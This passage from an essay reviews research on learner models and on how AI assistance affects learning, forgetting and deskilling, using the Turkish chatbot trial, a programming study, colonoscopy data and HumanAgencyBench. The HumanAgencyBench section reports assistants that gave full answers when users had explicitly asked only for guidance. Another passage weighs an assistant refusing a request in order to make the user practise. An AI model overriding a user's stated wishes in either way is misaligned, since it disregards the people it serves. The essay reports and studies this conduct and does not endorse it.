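Finding the right probabilities is harder than using them. *Revisiting the Regularity of Student Learning Rate* (Lee, Klotz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that models of this kind can make nearly the same predictions with quite different settings. For example, two versions of the model might both set the chance of learning at 10% and the chance of a slip at 5%. One assumes that 40% of beginners already know the skill and that guesses are right 20% of the time. The other assumes that no beginner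 knows it and that guesses are right half the time. Both predict that 50% of first answers will be correct, and their predicted averages also match on every later question. Yet after five attempts, the first version estimates that 65% of learners know the skill, and the second 41%. The versions differ in how often they predict a learner will get both of the first two questions right (39% and 27%), but one person's answers would be far too few to reveal this.

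Srivastava and colleagues (2022) note that knowledge tracing has generally needed either experts to label the skills by hand or records from very many students. It is also easier to apply to right and wrong answers than to continuous movement.

*Automated Curriculum Design for High-dimensional Human Motor Learning* (Kamboj, Ranganathan and colleagues, 2026) applied a more elaborate learner model to movement. Thirty-six people wore a glove that used the movements of 20 finger joints to move a cursor, and had to work out how to reach four targets. For one group, a computer estimated each person's hidden skill as they practised and chose the next target by predicting four attempts ahead. This group learned 80% of the task in 109 fewer attempts than a group given random targets, and 80 fewer than a group in which each person always practised whatever they were doing worst.

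Those figures rely partly on the same learner model that chose the targets. The planned schedule also did better than the random one on a more independent measure, the straightness of the cursor's path. People on the planned schedule took about 50 attempts to reach the strictest standard, compared with about 79 for those on the random schedule.

The assistant also needs to know how quickly Ana learns, which may vary less between people than one would expect. In 2023 Koedinger and colleagues analysed 1.3 million practice attempts by nearly 7,000 students of mathematics, science and language. They estimated each student's starting level and learning rate, or how much the student gained from each attempt, and found that starting levels varied a great deal but learning rates hardly varied. According to Lee and colleagues' summary of the results, a student at the 25th percentile for starting knowledge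 needed about 13 attempts to reach 80% accuracy, and a student at the 75th needed about 4. A student at the 25th percentile for learning rate needed about 8 attempts, and a student at the 75th needed about 7.

Several other groups have found the same pattern. *Replicating an “Astonishing Regularity in Student Learning Rate”*, by Simpson, Norberg and Fancsali, who work for an educational software company, found it in a large and varied sample of students. *Mathematics Matters or Maybe Not* found it in chemistry students, and *Personalized AI Practice Replicates Learning Rate Regularity at Scale*, by Beauchesne and colleagues (2026), reports it for AI-generated practice material. Koedinger notes in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Myth of the Fast Learner* that the 2023 data came from systems that create good conditions for learning, with active students and immediate feedback. Ana may lack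 these conditions when she is alone with her keyboard.

Lee and colleagues show that the size of the differences in learning rate also depends on which attempts one analyses. Learning usually slows with practice, so a straight line through hundreds of attempts is flatter than a line through the first few. When they kept only each student's first ten attempts at a skill, the estimated spread in learning rates grew by a median of 118%, while the spread in starting knowledge barely changed. Combining their medians as if they described a single course suggests that a student at the 25th percentile for learning rate would need roughly nine attempts to go from 65% to 80% accuracy, while a student at the 75th would need roughly five. That is a real difference, though still smaller than the one in starting knowledge.

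Other studies disagree about how much learning rates vary. In *Relating Natural Language Aptitude to Individual Differences in Learning Programming Languages*, the fastest person in a group learning Python moved through the lessons two and a half times as quickly as the slowest. However, speed through a course partly reflects what people already know and can do, and comparing the fastest and slowest learners shows a wider gap than comparing percentiles would. *Evaluating Individual Differences in Implicit Perceptual-Motor Learning* is closer to piano practice because it studies how people learn sequences of movements without conscious effort. It found no stable differences between people in four experiments. For a beginner like Ana, an average rate is probably a sensible first guess, provided the assistant revises it once she starts.

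Even if everyone gained the same amount from each attempt, they would not all be ready at the same time. If the tune takes 120 attempts, someone who manages ten a day needs 12 days, while someone who manages two needs 60 and misses the party. An assistant therefore has to estimate how much time Ana has and how much of it she will spend practising.

People seem to differ much more in how quickly they forget. *Estimating time-related decline from mathematics platform logs* calculated a rate of decline for each of 2,108 learners. The rate at the 75th percentile was about 33 times the rate at the 25th. Some of this spread may be error, since a few estimates reached the highest value the method allowed. But an assistant that assumed an average rate of forgetting would probably be wrong about many people.

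### When the estimates are wrong

If an assistant overestimates how fast Ana learns, it may start lessons that leave her worse off. In the ten-period model with zero credit, lessons that take L periods give a total of 50 − 2L, compared with 40 for leaving her alone. An assistant that expects the lessons to take two periods forecasts 46, but if they take six, the total is only 38. The mistake does become visible after two periods, when she still can't play.

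An underestimate of how quickly Ana can learn is harder to detect. If the assistant expects lessons to take six periods when two would be enough, it never offers them. Ana then doesn't practise, so nothing corrects the estimate. A short trial lesson would test the estimate, and she could still decline the lesson.

Mistakes about a learner's present skill affect how much help she gets. In the earlier example, an advanced learner had a 6.5% chance of improving with little help and a 4% chance with a lot. A coach that mistook her for a novice would give her too much help and slow her progress. The help would also make her performance look better, so the coach should measure progress by unassisted performance. A coach that mistook a novice for an advanced learner would give too little help, and the novice would fail repeatedly. In the example, this cuts the novice's chance of improving from 8.4%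 to 4.4%, and it might well make a real beginner give up.

Forgetting matters most after the lessons have ended. Suppose Ana learns the tune perfectly ten days before the party and doesn't play it again. Her chance of getting through it at the party will be 79% if it halves every 30 days, but 50% if it halves every ten. If the assistant assumed the slower rate and the faster one was true, it might skip a reminder that she badly needed. If it overestimated forgetting, she would spend some evenings on unnecessary practice. That is a much smaller problem for one tune, but it could become a nuisance if the assistant did the same for every skill she had.

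Kamboj and colleagues used simulations to test the effect of a wrong learner model. Their planner chose practice for one simulated participant using a model fitted to another. The participant learned less well, and the harm grew as the planner planned further ahead, because it then relied more on the incorrect model. This is a problem for an assistant that values Ana's future options, because it has to plan far ahead to detect any benefit from teaching her.

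To remedy this, they made the choice of targets partly random. A moderate amount of randomness improved learning when the model was wrong but slowed it when the model was right, and too much was harmful in both cases. They had originally added randomness because the planner sometimes alternated between the same two targets in pilot tests, which was efficient according to the model, but participants found it monotonous and tiring.

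## What AI help does to the skills people learn and keep

Most people who get help from AI ask a general chatbot rather than a system built for learners, such as Proximal State Nudging or Learning to Coach. The chatbot will usually do the task for them if they want it to. Researchers have begun to measure how well people perform alone after this kind of help. A model that treats people's skills as fixed would predict no change in that performance.

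### A chatbot in mathematics lessons

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, tested two chatbots on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four 90-minute sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems on it and then took an exam without any help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

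The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some students had only their textbook and notes. Others could also use GPT Base, a plain chat window running OpenAI's GPT-4. A third group had GPT Tutor, which ran on the same model but was given the teachers' solutions, their notes on common mistakes and an instruction to give hints instead of answers. The table combines the average for the textbook group with the estimated effects in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper.

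| Practice with | Practice score | Exam score, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% but lowered exam scores by 17%, a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation. GPT Tutor more than doubled practice scores and left exam scores almost unchanged. The margin of error for its effect on exam scores runs from a 9% loss to a 7% gain, so the tutor may have helped or harmed a little.

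An assistant that judged its help by the practice scores would prefer GPT Base to the textbook, even though students who used the textbook did better on the exam. The students' own reports wouldn't have corrected this mistake, because those who used GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better on the exam than they had. This is a problem for an assistant that leaves the choice of help to the person, since the person may not know how much less they are learning because of it.

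GPT Base also gave many wrong answers. When Bastani and colleagues sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?", it was right only 51% of the time. Its faulty reasoning lowered scores on the affected practice problems but had no clear effect on the matching exam problems. The researchers conclude that the harm came mainly from students using the chatbot as a crutch. If so, a more accurate chatbot wouldn't remove the harm. Current models would get nearly all of these problems right, which would give students even less reason to work them out themselves.

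AI help can also improve later results. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, a study of 274 people, compared mathematics hints by ChatGPT with hints by human tutors and with no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's hints and 1.85% with no help. The gains from human tutors' hints were smaller than those from ChatGPT's, but not by enough to rule out chance. One possible reason GPT Tutor did not produce a similar gain is that the Turkish students without a chatbot had their books and had just had a lesson on the topic.

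### Six ways of using the same assistant

Programmers often have to learn something new to finish a job. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. Half, chosen at random, had an AI assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Shen and Tamkin asked everyone to finish as fast as possible, then gave them a quiz on Trio to take without AI.

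The programmers with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.010). They were not reliably faster, although all 26 finished and four of the others ran out of time. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves. A keyboard that let some of Ana's wrong notes sound would similarly give her errors to fix.

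Recordings of people using the assistant revealed six patterns.

| What people did with the assistant | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
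| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working. The seven who asked only about concepts may already have been more curious or more able, so the table doesn't show that their questions caused the higher scores. But it suggests that a learner model needs to include how someone uses help as well as how much help is available. Two people who received finished code and then asked about it scored 86% on average.

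In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the programmers who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot, even after stricter warnings. If an assistant refused to play the tune to make Ana practise, she might simply open another app.

The results of other studies are mostly similar: good results with AI don't by themselves carry over to work done without it. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's posts, emails and performance reviews, but their later work without it was no better. In a study by Wiles and colleagues, consultants with no technical background could do data science with AI but lost the ability when they lost access. Wiles and colleagues call this kind of help an "exoskeleton", which in the terms used earlier is an external capability. Neither result means that anyone became worse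 at anything. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of studies in education, warns more strongly that general chatbots can harm critical thinking when students use them without safeguards built into the teaching.

### Doctors after the arrival of AI

People who already have a skill might lose it when AI takes over part of the work. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. The adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, is a standard measure of a doctor's performance.

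Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that at the end of 2021 began using AI on some days but not others. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share that found at least one adenoma, a precancerous growth, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

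The study has no comparison group of doctors who never used AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the clinics filled the gap with patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 before AI was introduced to 1,382 afterwards, including those done with AI. Busier doctors might look less carefully, and the researchers had no record of how long each examination took. The patients were also different. The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for everything. Rates fell most at the clinics where they had started highest, which can happen by chance alone when an unusually good period ends.

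The examinations with AI make the result harder to interpret. Doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before they had any AI. The doctors may have become worse, with the AI making up only part of the loss, which is close to how Budzyń and colleagues read it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would have lowered the rates both with and without AI.

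Even if AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that people who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment on breast scans in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support. To dismiss other explanations based on the passage of time, they also argue that the skills of such experienced doctors were unlikely to change much in a few months. That argument also counts against the idea that three months of AI use erased abilities built over decades. A pianist who plays badly because she is distracted still has the ability to play. The distinction hardly matters to patients, but an assistant would need to know whether to offer retraining or a reminder to concentrate.

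Some evidence also points the other way. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results a reassuring signal about colonoscopy with AI. A trial that randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, then tested all of them without it, would be much more informative than either study.

### How quickly a lost skill comes back

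A lost skill is much less of a problem if it returns after an afternoon's practice. Bastani, Shen, Budzyń and their colleagues did not follow anyone through relearning, so their results don't show how long the damage would last.

Older research on memory gives some reason to hope that people can relearn lost skills faster than they first learned them. In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that relearning lists of nonsense syllables took him less time than learning them, even when he could no longer recite them. After a month, relearning still took about a fifth less time. But he tested only himself, and memorizing syllables is not much like playing a tune or performing a colonoscopy.

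The speed of relearning makes a large difference in the ten-period model. At zero credit, Ana the pianist lost 5 points when the assistant played for five periods and she never relearned the tune. If she does relearn it, she loses 2 points in each period of lessons, because she has three options instead of five. Her total loss would be 4 points if relearning took the two periods a beginner needs, and 2 points if it took one. If it took more than two and a half periods, she would lose fewer points by not relearning the tune.

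Giving full credit for a skill that someone could relearn sets the loss to zero, as if relearning took no time or effort. The right loss for each skill depends on a number that researchers would have to measure, and that number could be quite different for reading a map, playing a tune and finding adenomas.

### When reliance and skill affect each other

Ana may practise less as she comes to rely on the assistant, then rely on it more as her playing gets worse. Two mathematical models from 2026 describe what could happen next.

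In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, θ is a person's skill and p is the share of tasks that the person hands to an AI, both between 0 and 1. They change at the rates

θ: θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − p)(1 − θ) − Δpθ]

p: κp(1 − p) × [(1 − θ)² − (1 − θₐ)²].

The first line describes how skill changes with practice and disuse, and Δ sets how fast it decays when people delegate. The second line compares people's errors with those of an AI whose skill is θₐ. People delegate more when the AI does better than they do and less when it does worse, and κ sets how quickly they adjust.

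If the share of tasks a person delegates, p, stays fixed, their skill settles at (1 − p) ÷ (1 − p + Δp). With Δ at 2, someone who always delegates 30% of tasks ends up with a skill of 0.54. If p can change, the person ends up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and complete delegation, depending on the starting point.

Suppose Ana and the AI both have a skill of 0.5, and Δ is 2. The boundary for her starting level of delegation is one third. If she starts by delegating 30% of her playing, her skill slowly rises, she finds that she does better than the AI, and she eventually stops delegating. If she starts at 40%, her skill falls, the AI looks better to her, and she ends up delegating everything.

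If a better AI arrives, with a skill of 0.8, the boundary at Ana's level of skill drops to 11% or lower, so the Ana who delegates 30% also loses her skill. A learner model that treated her reliance as constant would not predict this. A short trial would not reveal it either, because in the model that gives this boundary, someone less skilled than the AI can perform better with it at first but eventually perform worse than if they had never used it.

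The all-or-nothing outcome comes partly from simplifying. When the paper assumes people can learn something from studying the AI's work, the worst outcome is no longer zero skill. With suitable numbers, Ana would keep about a sixth of full skill. There are still two possible outcomes, with a boundary between them.

Nobody has tested any of this on data from real learners. The paper shows how to estimate the numbers from records of repeated tasks, but its worked example uses invented records. It also states what would count against the theory, such as a finding that people's early reliance on AI had no effect on their later skill after accounting for their initial skill.

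### The enrichment paradox

The other model applies to whole populations and comes with a more alarming prediction. In Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, human capability H and delegation D change at the rates

H: α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

D: γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD(1 − D)D̄.

Here α is the speed of learning, β is the speed of forgetting and K is the capability of the AI. The last term adds social pressure, since people delegate more when the average delegation around them, D̄, is high. The small number ε lets someone with no capability start learning.

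Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people using AI at different levels of capability (K). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but fell to 0.59 at a K of 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and less than 0.05 at 0.95. They call this the enrichment paradox, after a result in ecology where a richer food supply destabilises a population. They put the threshold for the decline at about 0.85, or between 0.82 and 0.92 under other assumptions. By their comparison of AI with human experts on four tests, GPT-4 had already reached 0.86 in March 2023.

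The threshold depends on how people are simulated. In the equations alone, a fully skilled population that delegates nothing remains stable until K reaches 1. In the simulations, chance events push individuals over the boundary before K reaches 1.

Park and colleagues also simulated remedies, with K at 0.9. Requiring people to do 20% of tasks without AI raised their final capability from 0.16 to 0.31. The paper emphasises that this is a 92% increase, but it is still less than a third of full capability. Requiring 40% raised it to 0.53. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ended at 0.35 instead of 0.13, because people had to practise. Heitzig and Potham's assistant would only assume that it might break down, which gives people no practice unless the assistant responds by teaching them.

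The evidence for the model is weaker than the fitted curves suggest. For each of four fields, Park and colleagues took one figure for the loss of skill and chose the value of β that reproduced it. Choosing β this way can always match a single figure. They also treat the 17% gap in the Turkish trial as a decline over four sessions, but it was a difference between groups of students, averaged over exams on different topics, and nobody measured whether those students forgot anything.

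For a broader test, Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022. Three numbers accounted for 95% of the variation. However, they measured delegation by internet use, almost all of the period came before modern chatbots, and school results change for many other reasons. They acknowledge that current evidence supports their rates of forgetting but not the threshold, which they call a hypothesis. Given how they obtained the rates, this seems to overstate the evidence for them.

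The prediction that lost skills are almost impossible to recover also depends on the assumed value of ε, which determines how slowly people with little capability learn in the model. At the value Park and colleagues normally use, 0.01, people who have lost everything at first relearn about 25 times more slowly than people at half of full capability learn. If ε is 0.25, they at first relearn only 1.5 times more slowly. The higher value is surely closer to the truth for Ana, who begins with no skill and has six weeks, because complete beginners do learn a tune in time for a party.

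### Whether assistants encourage learning

*HumanAgencyBench* tests what kind of help assistants tend to give. It includes 500 questions about learning, each from a simulated user. In one, a statistics student asks why a measure of fit keeps falling as they add variables to an analysis, and asks the assistant to guide them "without directly explaining it".

Another language model marks each reply, starting from 10 points and taking some away for each fault, down to a minimum of zero:

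- 7 points for giving the final answer
- 5 for giving a method that leaves the student nothing to think about
- 4 for asking no guiding questions
- 4 for leaving out the necessary background
- 2 for not pointing to further learning
- 2 for a confusing or badly pitched explanation

An assistant that gives the answer can therefore score at most 3. The average across 25 models was 33.5%. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus scored highest, at 62.0%, and OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, scored 42.9%. A typical reply explained every step and then stated the answer, even though the user had asked for the opposite. The models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer assistants could do much better or worse, since scores on some of the benchmark's other tests changed sharply between model generations.

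The test is easier than its name suggests in one respect, because the user has already said they want to learn. It measures whether assistants go along with that wish, and doesn't cover users like Ana, who might simply ask to hear the tune. Each test also ends after one reply, whereas a good teacher might explain something fully after the student had tried and failed three times.

A high score on *HumanAgencyBench* also doesn't show that anyone learned more. GPT Tutor gave hints and withheld answers, much as the benchmark's marking scheme requires, and its students did no better on their exam than those with textbooks. *HumanAgencyBench* recommends randomized trials in schools to measure how this behaviour affects students.

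### A good score today and a skill next month

The Turkish students took their exam in the same session as the practice, and the programmers took their quiz straight after the tasks. Both trials measure what people could do alone within a couple of hours of getting help. Neither tested them after a gap as long as the six weeks before Ana's party.

Early scores can rank two kinds of help in the wrong order. Suppose one teaching method leaves Ana with an 80% chance of getting through the tune tonight, but that chance halves every ten days without practice. Another method leaves her with a 60% chance, which halves every 30 days. The first method is better tonight but worse after a week. After six weeks without practice, her chances are about 4% with the first method and 23% with the second. Early scores could also understate or overstate the effect of AI help. Students who struggled without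 a chatbot might remember more later, which would widen the gap in the Turkish results, or everyone might forget the topic by the summer, which would close it.

Longer studies don't automatically solve this. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combines the results of many studies, found no significant difference in the effects of AI between shorter and longer courses of use. But that result doesn't show whether skills last, because students can use AI for a whole term and take their test on the last day. Testing for lasting skill requires a delay between the end of the help and the test.

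A better trial would randomly assign people to different kinds of help, test them without it immediately and again some weeks later, then retrain them and time how long they took to return to their best performance. The second test would show how much skill they had kept, and the retraining time would show how much a lost skill was still worth as an option.

An assistant could collect some of this information in daily use. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* recommends occasional, randomly chosen tasks without AI, because the tasks people choose to do alone may not be typical. On a few random evenings, the assistant could ask Ana to play some of the tune without help. These tests would also give her practice, so frequent tests would slow her forgetting.
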